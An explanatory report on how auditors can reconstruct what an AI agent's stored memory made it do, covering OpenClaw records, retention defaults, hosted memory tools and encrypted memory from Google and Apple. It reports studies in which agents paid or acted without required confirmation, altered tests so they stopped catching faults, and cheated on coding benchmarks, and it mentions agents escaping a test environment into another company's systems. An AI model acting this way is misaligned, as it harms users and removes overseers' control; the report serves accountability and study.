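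The settings file records the agent's model, messaging channels and permissions. OpenClaw also kept earlier copies of this file, each with the time of its last change. An examiner can look up the settings for a given day in the latest copy from before that day, and compare successive copies to see what the owner changed. This history is only approximate, but it could show that somebody relaxed a permission the week before a bad payment.

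Scheduled tasks have their own definitions and logs, which help identify actions the agent took without an immediately preceding request. An agent can also start temporary helpers called subagents. In a subagent's transcript, the main agent's instructions appear under the label "user", so a careless examiner could attribute them to the owner. The best protection against that mistake is the session index, which may record each subagent's parent.

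### What the disk does not preserve reliably

The most important gap is the exact context, which OpenClaw sent to the model but did not save in full. The session index sometimes listed which files had gone into the context and how many characters each had contributed. An examiner could compare the count for MEMORY.md with the file's present length, and a mismatch would suggest that somebody had changed the file. However, the list could be missing or describe only the latest state. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, and the transcript marks where this happened.

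Later versions of OpenClaw record more, according to its documentation. By default, the program now captures a "trajectory" of each run, including events called "context.compiled" and "prompt.submitted". The export instructions include a warning that an exported trajectory can contain prompts, model messages, tool descriptions and tool results. These records may supply much of what was missing, but Gruber and Hilgert's experiments predate the documented version, and someone would need to repeat them to find out how complete the records are.

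Edits made outside the agent are harder to recover. When the agent reads or changes a note with its file tools, the transcript records the operation and the text, so an examiner can rebuild earlier versions of the note. If the owner opens MEMORY.md in a text editor and deletes a line, OpenClaw does not record the change. The operating system may have recorded when the file was last changed, but the timestamp does not show what was deleted.

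How much of the model's reasoning an examiner can read depends on what the developer returns. Some models return their full reasoning as text, while Claude and Gemini return summaries and an encrypted record that the examiner cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and helpful. They caution that reasoning models often leave out the cues that shaped their answers, so even the full text would not reliably explain why the agent paid.

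In the version studied, OpenClaw deleted runtime logs, which record the program's own operations, after 24 hours, and users had no setting to change this. The deletion ran when the program started or its logging settings changed, so a log could survive longer on a machine that nobody restarted. These logs provide a second record of tool calls. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, somebody may have tampered with the transcript. An examiner who arrives a week later usually cannot make that check.

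The study covered only one operating system and a selection of actions, and left out the computer's working memory, network traffic and companion phone apps. The researchers also did not test how long the evidence survives in ordinary use.

### Why the same request can leave different traces

Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs, even when they fixed everything under their control. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a file listing things for the agent to check periodically. With conventional software, an examiner can often repeat an action and expect the same files to change.

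They give three reasons. A model generates text partly at random, so the same context can lead to a different choice of tool. The context also varies, because notes and other files change between runs. Outside services can also return different results at different times, which affects what the agent does next.

Settings files, stored credentials and the directory layout were the same in every run, but the agent's reasoning, the sequence of tools it used and its notes differed. An examiner can therefore rely on finding the settings file in its usual place, but the agent could have written a payment rule in MEMORY.md, USER.md, a daily note, a skill or a scheduled task. Failing to find the rule in one of these places is little evidence that it is absent from the others.

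Repeating the request is also a poor way to find out why a payment happened. If a copy of the bookkeeping agent received the fraudulent invoice again and asked for approval, this would not show that the original agent had asked. An examiner could repeat the run many times to estimate how often the agent pays without asking, but the estimate would depend on how closely the examiner had reconstructed the original context.

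### Dating the rule about invoices

Suppose the owner runs the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, with a hosted model, and talks to the agent through Telegram. On 3 March she writes, "Stop asking me about the stationery, just pay for it." On 12 May the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, and on 20 May an examiner receives a copy of the disk.

The examiner finds "do not ask before paying invoices" in MEMORY.md. The file's timestamp shows only when the file was last changed, possibly to add an unrelated note about a holiday. But a search of the transcripts for the rule's wording finds the tool call the agent used to add it on 3 March. The entries before that call lead back to the owner's message, which includes her Telegram name, her user number and the time.

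The examiner now knows when the agent wrote the rule and which sentence prompted it, and can see that the agent turned a remark about stationery into a rule about every invoice. The examiner could not have concluded this from Mem0's default storage, because it keeps no transcript.

The events of 12 May are less certain. The transcript contains the payment request and its result, and the summary of the model's reasoning may mention an instruction not to ask. No later tool call removes the rule, so it was probably still in the file. But the owner could have deleted the rule by hand in April and restored it on 19 May to make the agent look responsible, and the transcripts would not show either change. The log that could have helped confirm the 12 May transcript is probably gone.

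If the owner had typed the rule into MEMORY.md herself, the examiner would find no tool call that added it. The missing call would not prove that she wrote the rule, since another program on her computer could have added it. The examiner could narrow the date if the agent had opened the file with its reading tool. The rule must have been added between the last recorded reading without it and the first with it, unless someone had removed it and put it back in the meantime. Because OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md automatically, the agent may rarely need to open it this way, and the interval could be months long.

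Old backups of the computer would help more. If a backup from 1 April contained the rule and one from 25 March did not, the examiner could tell, without relying on the agent's records, that the rule was added between those dates.

### How long agent frameworks keep their records

OpenClaw's maintainers have changed its retention defaults several times in 2026. A copy of the spring documentation in a project called openskynet lists "warn" as the default mode, in which OpenClaw reported old sessions but deleted nothing. By July, the documentation listed "enforce" as the default, with an age limit of 30 days and a cap of 500 entries in the session index. The owner's conversation of 3 March could therefore have been safe until an update made it due for clean-up.

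The current defaults are more favourable to an examiner. OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* describes them as follows.

| Record | Default treatment in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | OpenClaw archives inactive ones after 30 days but keeps the transcript |
| Conversations the user deletes | OpenClaw keeps a compressed copy with no age limit |
| All session records for one agent | Clean-up starts above 10 GB and removes the oldest copies of deleted or reset conversations first |
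| Separate sessions for scheduled tasks | OpenClaw removes them from the session store after 24 hours |
| History of completed scheduled runs | 7 days, up to 2,000 entries per task and type |

An owner who deletes a conversation may not realize that a copy remains on her disk. Scheduled tasks have the shortest retention limits, though they are among the actions an auditor would most want to examine, because nobody may have been watching when they ran. If the bookkeeping agent pays bills in a scheduled session every morning, the entry for that session can disappear the next day, although an archived transcript may survive.

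Gruber and Hilgert examined transcripts stored as separate text files, but current versions of OpenClaw keep transcripts in a database for each agent, located at ~/.openclaw/agents/<agentId>/agent/openclaw-agent.sqlite according to its documentation. Their extraction tool may therefore need an update. On a machine that has moved to the new format, the old transcripts may still be in an import archive, which OpenClaw does not delete automatically.

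OpenClaw's logging documentation still lists a 24-hour limit for dated runtime logs. The user can now change where these logs are saved and how detailed they are, or silence them. The program also masks passwords, card numbers and similar secrets before saving logs and transcripts, while its tools receive the real values. Masking protects the owner if someone steals the files, but an examiner may not see exactly what a tool received.

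A newer record, described in OpenClaw's *Audit history*, lists which agent ran, when, which tools it used and how the run ended. It never contains prompts, messages or the details given to a tool. Queries go back no further than 30 days, and according to OpenClaw's documentation, "absence of a row proves nothing". An auditor could use the record to establish that the agent called the payment tool on 12 May, but would need another source for the recipient and the rule.

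Other frameworks store conversations differently. Hermes Agent, made by the AI developer Nous Research, stores the full message history in a local database, according to the developer's *Session Storage*. AutoGen kept the conversation only in the computer's working memory, so it was lost when the program stopped unless the operator had arranged to save it. An auditor can't assume that a self-hosted agent has a history just because OpenClaw keeps one.

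### Whom an auditor could ask

The device's owner can give an auditor the most. She has the notes, settings, transcripts and schedules, and can read everything in them except the encrypted reasoning. She can also export a trajectory, which OpenClaw allows only the agent's owner to do. But she can alter or delete the files as easily as she can copy them. And if she uses the agent only in her private life, European data protection law may not apply to her.

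She would also be unwise to hand over the whole .openclaw directory. It contains keys for her model account and credentials for her messaging channels, which a recipient could use to run up bills or send messages in the agent's name. An auditor should ask for a copy without them, or have the owner cancel them first. The transcripts may also contain messages from customers or relatives who never agreed to an audit.

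A hosting company is also involved if the owner rents a server to keep her agent running all day. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) links to instructions for Microsoft's Azure, DigitalOcean, Hetzner and several other hosts. The agent's files are then stored on the rented server and, according to OpenClaw's documentation, will not match the data on the owner's Mac. An auditor who examined only her own computer could wrongly conclude that the agent had no memory.

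The server company could often copy the virtual disk, much as Gruber and Hilgert did in their experiments, and the notes on it would be readable unless the owner had encrypted them. The company's older backups could also reveal edits the owner had made by hand. The company would probably not know the server was running an AI agent, so an auditor would have to identify the customer's account.

The messaging platform has the conversation between the owner and her agent if it keeps messages and can read them. Telegram might be able to confirm that she wrote about stationery on 3 March, which would help check the transcript. A service with end-to-end encryption could not supply the text. Neither platform would have MEMORY.md or the agent's tool calls, except for anything the agent had repeated in a message. The owner can also use OpenClaw through a web page on her own machine, so there may be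 no messaging platform to ask.

OpenClaw puts MEMORY.md in the model's instructions, so the developer of a hosted model may have the context that the disk lacks, including the invoice rule. If the developer kept the request of 12 May, that record would be the best evidence of what the model was given. The developer may also be able to read the encrypted reasoning. An auditor would have to act quickly, because developers may keep requests only briefly.

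OpenClaw users can switch models during a conversation, so several developers may each have part of the evidence. The transcript records each switch, so the auditor could use it to identify which developer to approach about the payment. With a local model, there is no developer to ask. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a monitor that can show a user in real time what her agent sends out. It would help with a later investigation only if she had installed it beforehand and saved the results.

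OpenClaw's maintainers have none of the owner's notes or transcripts because she stores nothing with them, so a demand that they hand over her invoice rule would produce nothing. They do decide what a new installation records by default and when it deletes those records. A single release could make the program keep runtime logs for 30 days instead of one for everyone who installs it and keeps the default settings. An owner who didn't want the longer record could change the settings, stay on an older version or edit the code.

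## What stored notes can and cannot tell an auditor

OpenClaw supplies a memory function and also decides where the notes go. A model developer can instead supply only the function and leave the files to its customer. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes this arrangement for Claude. A business turns the tool on by adding one entry to its requests, and must write a small program, called a handler, that carries out the model's file operations.

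### A memory function with the customer's files

Suppose the owner asks the bookkeeping app to deal with the morning's bills. Anthropic's software adds an instruction for the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. The model responds with a "view" command, and the app's handler returns a list of the files in its own storage. The model then requests a file of payment preferences, receives its text and starts on the bills. If new information comes up, the model sends a command to create or edit a file, and the handler writes the change to storage.

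The text of a note therefore passes through Anthropic's servers whenever the model writes or reads it. Anthropic leaves retention of the files to the customer, so an auditor who asked Anthropic for the owner's memory directory would get nothing. But Anthropic might still have the lines that the model recently read.

According to Anthropic, Claude reads whatever text the handler returns, so a handler that shortens files or removes account numbers can give the model something different from the stored note. An auditor would therefore need the handler's code as well as the files. Anthropic also advises customers to periodically delete files that nothing has accessed for a long time, so an old rule can disappear even though nobody withdrew it.

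The customer can have someone else store the memory. Supermemory, a memory service, offers a ready-made connection that saves each of Claude's memory files as a document in its own system. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a version that leaves the customer less to build, with files that developers can export and manage through Anthropic's interface. An auditor who knows only that an app uses "Claude's memory" therefore can't tell who holds the files.

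### From a deleted file to a payment run

The experiments by Liang and colleagues give good reason to doubt that an auditor could judge the danger by reading the notes.

In the experiment, agents worked on 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected in one of six ways, for example by telling it to stop asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. Each model went through 120 of these conversations, one for each pairing of chore and objection.

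The researchers then loaded a note into a fresh session and gave the agent one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of them, the agent could discover a reason to go back to the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. A language model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9. The agent's instructions were to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

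Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary question or check in fewer than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. After deleting some test results, Sonnet wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With that note, Sonnet sent the $1.2 million payment run to the unverified account in all ten attempts, compared with none without the note. The same note led it to cancel a home care visit at which a patient was due to receive eye drops, also in all ten attempts.

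These rates don't measure how often such failures happen to real users, because Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke failures and the notes came from short scripted sessions.

### Overbroad notes and overbroad use

A note can do harm because its wording is too broad, or because the agent applies it too broadly. Liang and colleagues make the distinction exact. Let H be the original conversation and m the memory of it. Write sc(H) for the situations in which the conversation justifies the remembered behaviour, sc(m) for the situations that the memory's wording covers, and sc_π(m) for those in which the agent π acts on it. A note is overbroad if

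sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅,

meaning that its wording covers at least one situation that the conversation did not. Now suppose the agent acts on the memory in a situation x outside sc(H). If x is in sc(m), the agent has followed an overbroad note. If x is outside sc(m), the agent has stretched the note beyond its wording.

Their minimal example has a single context, c₀, in which acting without asking is right. Everywhere else it is harmful. The agent could write either of two notes:

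m_full = (act, c₀)  or  m_gist = (act, ·).

The note m_full keeps the context, c₀, and m_gist drops it. An agent that follows the wording exactly does no harm with m_full. With m_gist, its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that the context is not c₀. If c₀ is buying stationery, and stationery accounts for a tenth of the firm's bills, the agent would wrongly skip approval for the other nine-tenths. An agent that applies notes beyond their stated context could do the same with m_full.

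Suppose an owner tells an agent that it can pay for stationery without asking, and the agent later pays an unknown supplier without asking. If the stored note says "Do not ask before paying invoices", it is too broad, and rewriting it might be enough to fix the problem. But if the note says "Pay for stationery without asking", a better note wouldn't help, and somebody would have to change the model or the framework.

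Both failures occurred in the experiments. On a five-level scale of scope, 93% of 599 notes were judged broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Raw transcripts by definition have the same scope as the conversation, but they still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Notes were usually worse, but keeping the user's exact words wouldn't have made the assistant safe.

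### Why reading the notes is not enough

A note's breadth was a poor guide to its danger. Liang and colleagues found that notes rated at or below the middle of the breadth scale led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest notes. An auditor who approved the narrower notes would have approved many that were almost as harmful as the broadest ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, compared with 69–94% for the Claude models, but its notes still increased unsafe actions on every set of tasks.

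Some harmful notes grant no permission. When users asked the agent to "prioritize speed here", most of the resulting notes recorded speed as a lasting goal. Such notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to between 51% and 72%. An auditor searching the bookkeeping store for words like "approve" or "confirm" could easily miss a note like "User values speed".

A note can even record a sound procedure. In another experiment, agents repaired ten outdated software tests and noted, correctly, that the code was fixed and the test needed updating. The researchers then gave them correct tests that had caught real faults, such as a permission check that granted an unknown user an administrator's rights. In 77% of runs with notes and 12% of runs without them, Opus 4.7 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The notes would probably have looked like good practice to anyone reading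 them.

The effect also varies greatly between versions of a model. The table gives the rate of unsafe actions on the 200 tasks where the agent should have gone back to the user.

| Model | Everyday tasks, no memory | Everyday tasks, own notes | Coding tasks, no memory | Coding tasks, own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79.0% | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 57.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
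| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 39.1% | 5.5% | 38.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16.1% | 1.3% | 15.2% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 5.0% |

Each model used notes it had written, so the differences reflect both how models write notes and how they use them. Still, an auditor who used Opus 4.8 to test a payment made by its predecessor, Opus 4.7, could conclude that the assistant was much safer than it had been. The newer version is also not safer in every respect. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, notes from test repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, the largest increase of any model in the comparison.

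### Risk that grows with the store

*Remembering More, Risking More* examines what happens as an agent's memory gets longer. Counting failures over time is a misleading way to measure this. When the researchers ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox, violations accumulated both with and without memory, because the company was collapsing and the emails were becoming more sensitive.

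They therefore took copies of the memory at different points and put the same requests to each copy, without saving anything new. Let T be the set of requests. Let Uₐ(x, ℓ) equal 1 if memory design a causes a violation on request x after ℓ earlier interactions, and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is

qₐ(ℓ) = (1/|T|) Σ Uₐ(x, ℓ), summed over all x in T.

The requests never change, so a rise in qₐ comes from the memory. On two invented streams of office work, qₐ rose to roughly 0.3–0.5 for designs that search widely through old material. For a design that favours recent material, it stayed mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. The upward trend generally remained when the interactions were shuffled, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. These rates come from a stress test using requests that at least one design had already failed. Randomly chosen requests showed the same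 trend at lower rates.

Stored entries that are harmless on their own can cause harm when an assistant combines them. In one case, an assistant had stored two authorized emails about severance payments, one of £15,000 and one of £25,000, and summarized them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised her £20,000. Neither email contained that figure, so an auditor checking the entries one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

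The researchers also tested OpenClaw and a similar framework called SecLaw. They planted unique fake credentials in the agents' files to make any exposure easy to detect, then added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer conversations to the memory. Exposures increased in all seven combinations of model and framework. With the same probes, the exposure rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw.

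An auditor would therefore want the whole store as it was on the day of the payment. Testing the invoice rule alone, or with a much earlier copy of the memory, could understate the risk. The size of the effect is uncertain. Liang and colleagues found that adding an unrelated user profile of about 1,200 characters to their notes changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most five percentage points. But that profile was far shorter than 20,000 tokens, and their notes already had a strong effect without it.

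### When the visible memory is incomplete

An owner who willingly hands over everything she can see may still leave something out. For *FORGETMENOT*, researchers invented two people with 83 personal attributes each and disclosed these attributes to five consumer assistants in ordinary conversations. They chose unusual values so that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. Then they deleted the chats, left the saved memory in place and compared what the memory page showed with what the assistant could answer.

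For ChatGPT, questions about single attributes revealed 31.3 percentage points more of the 83 attributes than the memory page did. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini displayed none of the attributes but revealed 34.9% and 30.1% of them when asked. For Claude, both methods revealed the same share. Specific questions revealed 19 points more on average than asking "What do you remember about me?" Answers also depended on wording. Copilot denied having the user's birth date when asked directly but disclosed it in response to a different kind of prompt.

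Deletion was also unreliable. The researchers deleted both the chats and the saved memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the correct value in 26.7% of its answers to specific questions, compared with 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. Some of the attributes missing from the memory page may therefore have come from chats that deletion had not fully removed. The study covered two invented people and free accounts during June and July 2026, so its figures for individual products could change quickly.

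The tests covered facts about a person, and nobody has shown that rules about payments go missing in the same way. The tests are still a good reason to ask the holder for the underlying records instead of relying on what the owner sees on screen. If an assistant rebuilt from the owner's exported list asks before paying and her live assistant doesn't, hidden state is one explanation to investigate.

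### A test for the invoice rule

To find out whether the rule caused the fraudulent payment, an auditor needs all three of the notes, the same version of the model and the same version of the framework. A different party may hold each. Suppose the bookkeeping app keeps its notes with a memory service and uses a hosted Claude model. The memory service has the notes, Anthropic controls access to the model, and the app company has the handler, the instructions and the descriptions of the payment tool. If the owner ran OpenClaw instead, she would have the notes on her own disk and anyone could download the framework, but Anthropic would still control access to the model.

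The auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Obtain a full copy of the store as it was on 12 May, the day of the payment, and keep the original untouched.

2. Set up the framework version that ran that day, with its original settings. Replace the payment tool with a dummy that reports success and moves no money.

3. Connect the exact model version. Liang and colleagues used fixed version names for this purpose. If the developer has withdrawn the version, the auditor can test only a substitute.

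4. Submit a stationery bill, a bill from a regular supplier and the fraudulent invoice under four conditions: with the complete store, with the invoice rule removed, with the rule narrowed to stationery, and with no memory.

5. Restore the store before every run, so that notes from one run can't influence the next, and count how often the agent pays without asking.

If the agent pays the fraudulent invoice with the complete store but asks before paying when the rule is removed, the rule is very probably responsible. If it also pays with the narrowed rule, it is applying the note more broadly than it is written, and correcting the owner's file won't solve the problem. If it pays with no memory, the auditor should look at the model or the app's instructions.

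Ten runs per condition would be too few. If an agent pays without asking in a quarter of runs, the auditor would still have about a 6% chance of never seeing it do so in ten runs (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). With 100 runs, the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, even if it occurred in only 3% of runs.

The same request can lead to different actions, as Gruber and Hilgert found with OpenClaw, so the result would be an estimate of how the assistant tended to behave. An auditor could compare it with any logs that remain.

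### How much access to the model the test requires

For this test, the auditor has to send inputs to the model and read its replies, but doesn't need the model's weights. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what auditors gain from deeper access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see. None of the tasks involved memory, so the results apply here only by analogy.

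One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network helped much more than access to the model's internal calculations did. The invoice test also compares average outcomes, with and without the rule, so it should benefit more from additional runs than from access to those calculations.

Deeper access mattered more when the company under audit might cheat. In the second task, a developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. Auditors who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. The bookkeeping app company could do something similar by offering to run the test itself and quietly removing the rule first. The replies would then be genuine but based on the wrong context. The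 auditor could avoid this by getting a copy of the notes from the memory service and running the test independently.

The third task was to detect lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. Detectors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. So even an auditor with access to a model's internals couldn't rely on such a detector to explain an unusual payment.

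In practice, auditors may not get even basic access to the model. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model. Under those terms, an auditor could read the bookkeeping assistant's notes and logs but couldn't test what the model did with them.

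## Memory that only the user's device can unlock: Google and Apple

The investigators at OpenAI could read logs but couldn't query the main model. With some new assistants, an auditor might be able to query the model easily but not read the notes, which would be locked with keys that exist only on the user's phone or laptop. Google plans to store memories in this form on its own servers, so it would hold a great deal of adapted state that it couldn't read.

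The plan extends Private AI Compute, a system that runs Google's Gemini models for tasks too demanding for a phone. Google's launch post, *Private AI Compute* (November 2025), gives two early uses on Pixel phones: suggestions from a feature called Magic Cue and summaries of voice recordings. The system had no memory at that stage. According to Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), it discarded a user's data at the end of each session, and no employee could read the data even in an emergency. On 23 September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a "persistent memory layer" that would work across a user's devices.

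### How Google's memory would work

Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* describes the design of this kind of assistant. If the owner of the bookkeeping firm used one, and its memory contained the rule "do not ask before paying invoices", the assistant would handle her morning's bills as follows.

1. Before the request, her memories sit on Google's servers in an encrypted database of her own. Only her devices have the keys.

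2. Her phone checks that the server is running genuine, unaltered software, then opens an encrypted channel to an enclave, a part of the server that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine.

3. The enclave temporarily decrypts her memories and the model works on the bills. Her phone presumably gives the enclave the means to decrypt them for this one request.

4. The enclave saves anything new, such as a note about a supplier, and encrypts the memories again.

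The rule about invoices is therefore readable on a Google computer for a short time. Encryption usually protects data in storage and in transit, but a prompt normally becomes plain text when a model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The enclave protects the prompt during that processing. Anthropic explains, in a paper on private use of AI models, that even the server's operating system can't read an enclave's memory, and that the hardware turns off the debugging tools an engineer could otherwise use to look inside.

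If a court ordered Google to preserve the owner's database, Google could probably keep a copy, but the owner could make it permanently unreadable by erasing the keys, unless Google builds in a way to recover them. The database can also change after every request, so a copy from 20 May might not show what the assistant remembered on 12 May.

Google does not appear to have released this memory since announcing it. Its examples, such as a laptop opening the assembly instructions that someone had viewed through smart glasses, are possible uses of the design, not available features.

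Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains that Gemini's ordinary memory saves the chats of signed-in adults to their personal Google accounts by default, and builds a profile from them. An auditor examining a Gemini user's assistant today would most likely be dealing with this profile, and the September announcement is no reason to think Google can't read it.

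### Apple's personal context

Apple announced a new generation of its assistant features, Apple Intelligence, in June 2026. Kumari reports that it relies on what Apple calls "personal context", which lets the assistant search a user's messages, emails, photos and other content to find information or complete a task. Some of what a memory service would store as a separate note therefore stays in the user's own correspondence. If the owner had once emailed an employee to say that stationery bills didn't need her approval, the assistant could find that email and treat it as an instruction. An auditor looking for a file of memories might find nothing relevant, but could perhaps get the email from the employee or from the company that runs the mailbox.

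Apple Intelligence handles a request on the device when it can. It sends larger jobs to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple says use the data only to fulfil the request and don't store it afterwards. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) lists complex reasoning and tool use by agents among the tasks that need the cloud. Paying an invoice is tool use, so the requests that most interest an auditor could easily be ones handled on a server that kept none of the data. Any lasting record of what the model received would have to be on the phone.

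Google supplies some of the machines and some of the technology behind Apple's models, but it can't read users' requests if the design works. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple used the technologies behind Gemini to build its own models, the Apple Foundation Models, which run on devices and in the cloud. For the most demanding tasks, Apple rents Google Cloud machines with NVIDIA processors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, confirm from Google's side that the two companies built this platform together. Apple controls the software on it, and Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

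| | Google's planned memory | Apple's personal context |
|---|---|---|
| Where the lasting data sit | An encrypted database on Google's servers | In the user's messages, emails, photos and other content |
| Who can read them | The user's devices, and an enclave during a request | The user, and anyone else who has a readable copy, such as an email's recipient |
| What the server keeps after a request | The updated database, encrypted | Nothing, according to Apple |
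| Whose model does the work | Google's Gemini | Apple's own models, built with the technologies behind Gemini |
| Who controls the server software | Google | Apple, including on Google's machines |

Not all of Apple's protections on Google's machines were in place when Apple announced them. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that the company would phase them in during a summer preview. Anyone investigating a request from those months would need to know which protections were working on the day it was made.

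### What outsiders can check about the servers

Both companies ask users to trust servers that they can't inspect, and both offer evidence in support.

Google publishes a digest of each program that handles private requests. A digest is a short number computed from the program's file, and any change to the file produces a different number. Someone with a copy of the program can use the digest to confirm that it is the version on Google's list, but the digest doesn't reveal what the program does. Apple promises to publish the programs themselves, along with research tools, and to give outside researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. For the new memory, according to Help Net Security, Google has revised its technical brief and released an independent auditor's results, along with a public log that lists its server software and that nobody should be able to alter unnoticed.

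A published list is only useful if the servers run what is on it. Attestation is a way to check this. The server's hardware measures the program it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key. Write b for the program, h(b) for its digest, σ for the signature and L for the list of approved digests. In simplified form, a phone sends its data only if

Verify(h(b), σ) = 1 and h(b) ∈ L.

The signature must be valid and the program must be on the list. Google's 2025 system checked this less directly. Google's own infrastructure checked each server and gave a secret key to those that passed, and the phone checked that a server had the key. Google said at the time that it would later let outside experts inspect the evidence.

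Attestation fails if someone steals the signing key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that a signature made with an extracted key looks the same as one from the proper chip, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. To reduce this risk, Apple requires proofs that rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. It also keeps a ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the system.

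Google's design depends more on Google, because its models run on TPUs, processors that Google designs itself. The 2025 brief describes their protection only as "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, or enclave). TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google has announced what it and the chipmaker AMD call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced protection of this kind, though important security details remain unpublished.

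An independent audit can find problems that neither a list nor a signature would reveal. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute with documentation and guidance from Google's engineers. Its checks included whether a crashing program could expose private data and which data the system's rules allowed out. It noted that its coverage of several components was limited. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group found a weakness in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, because the timing of traffic could give information away. The audit examined a system that retained nothing, so it is little help in judging the new memory.

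### Auditing the program and auditing its contents

All the evidence above concerns the program a server runs, not what is stored about a user. The attestation formula contains the program b but has no term for φ, the stored material. If one customer's memory contained the invoice rule and another's was empty, the same server would give both of their phones the same proof.

A privacy auditor doesn't need to open anyone's memory to check whether the program protects every possible φ. But someone investigating a fraudulent payment needs to know whether, for one particular φ and the invoice x, the model's likely responses π(· | x, Ret(φ, x)) differ from those it would give with an empty store. Even a perfect privacy audit wouldn't show this, because the investigator needs either the owner's memory or someone who can run the test with it.

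A successful privacy audit can even mean that the investigator has less to work with. According to Kerner, the AI company Cohere plans to open its server software so that independent auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log, export or leak customers' data. If they confirm this, an investigator will know that there are no server logs to request.

Google does collect some statistics from Private AI Compute, but only in anonymous form. The 2025 brief gives differential privacy as an example of the method, and its definition shows why such figures can't reveal one person's memory. Let D be the data of all users and D′ the same data with one user's entry changed. In its simplest form, a calculation M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

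P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

When ε is small, the published figure is almost as likely whether or not the owner's memory contains the rule. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that it did, then with ε = 0.5 (an illustrative value), no published figure could raise that estimate above about 15.5%. If Google decided to count standing permissions to pay, a regulator might still learn from such figures how common they are.

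### The case for locked memory, and its cost

A readable memory is a risk to the person it describes. Anirban Mukherji, who runs the security company miniOrange, told Kumari that once an assistant has standing access to personal data, the danger extends beyond a break-in to one account, because an attacker might manipulate the assistant into acting across everything it is connected to. Keys on the user's device don't prevent that manipulation, but they do stop curious employees and thieves who copy Google's databases from reading the data.

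They also protect users from the state. *PRIVATE.AI* (2026), a press release from a company that sells an encrypted chatbot, cites news reports that Britain's tax authority could force taxpayers and technology companies to hand over AI chat histories. The company profits from such fears, so its account is weak evidence of what the authority intends. But its sales pitch fairly describes what many users would want, which is a company that keeps nothing, so that "there is nothing meaningful to monetize, leak, or turn over". A spare key held by Google for auditors would remove this protection, because a thief could steal the key and a government could demand it.

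The drawback is that only the user can agree to an examination. This matters little when she has lost money and wants to know why, but much more if her assistant has cheated a supplier or disclosed an employee's illness, because the injured person would have to ask for evidence from the person who might be to blame. An auditor could compare an app company's records with the second copy held by a hosted memory service, but here the second copy is unreadable without the user's device.

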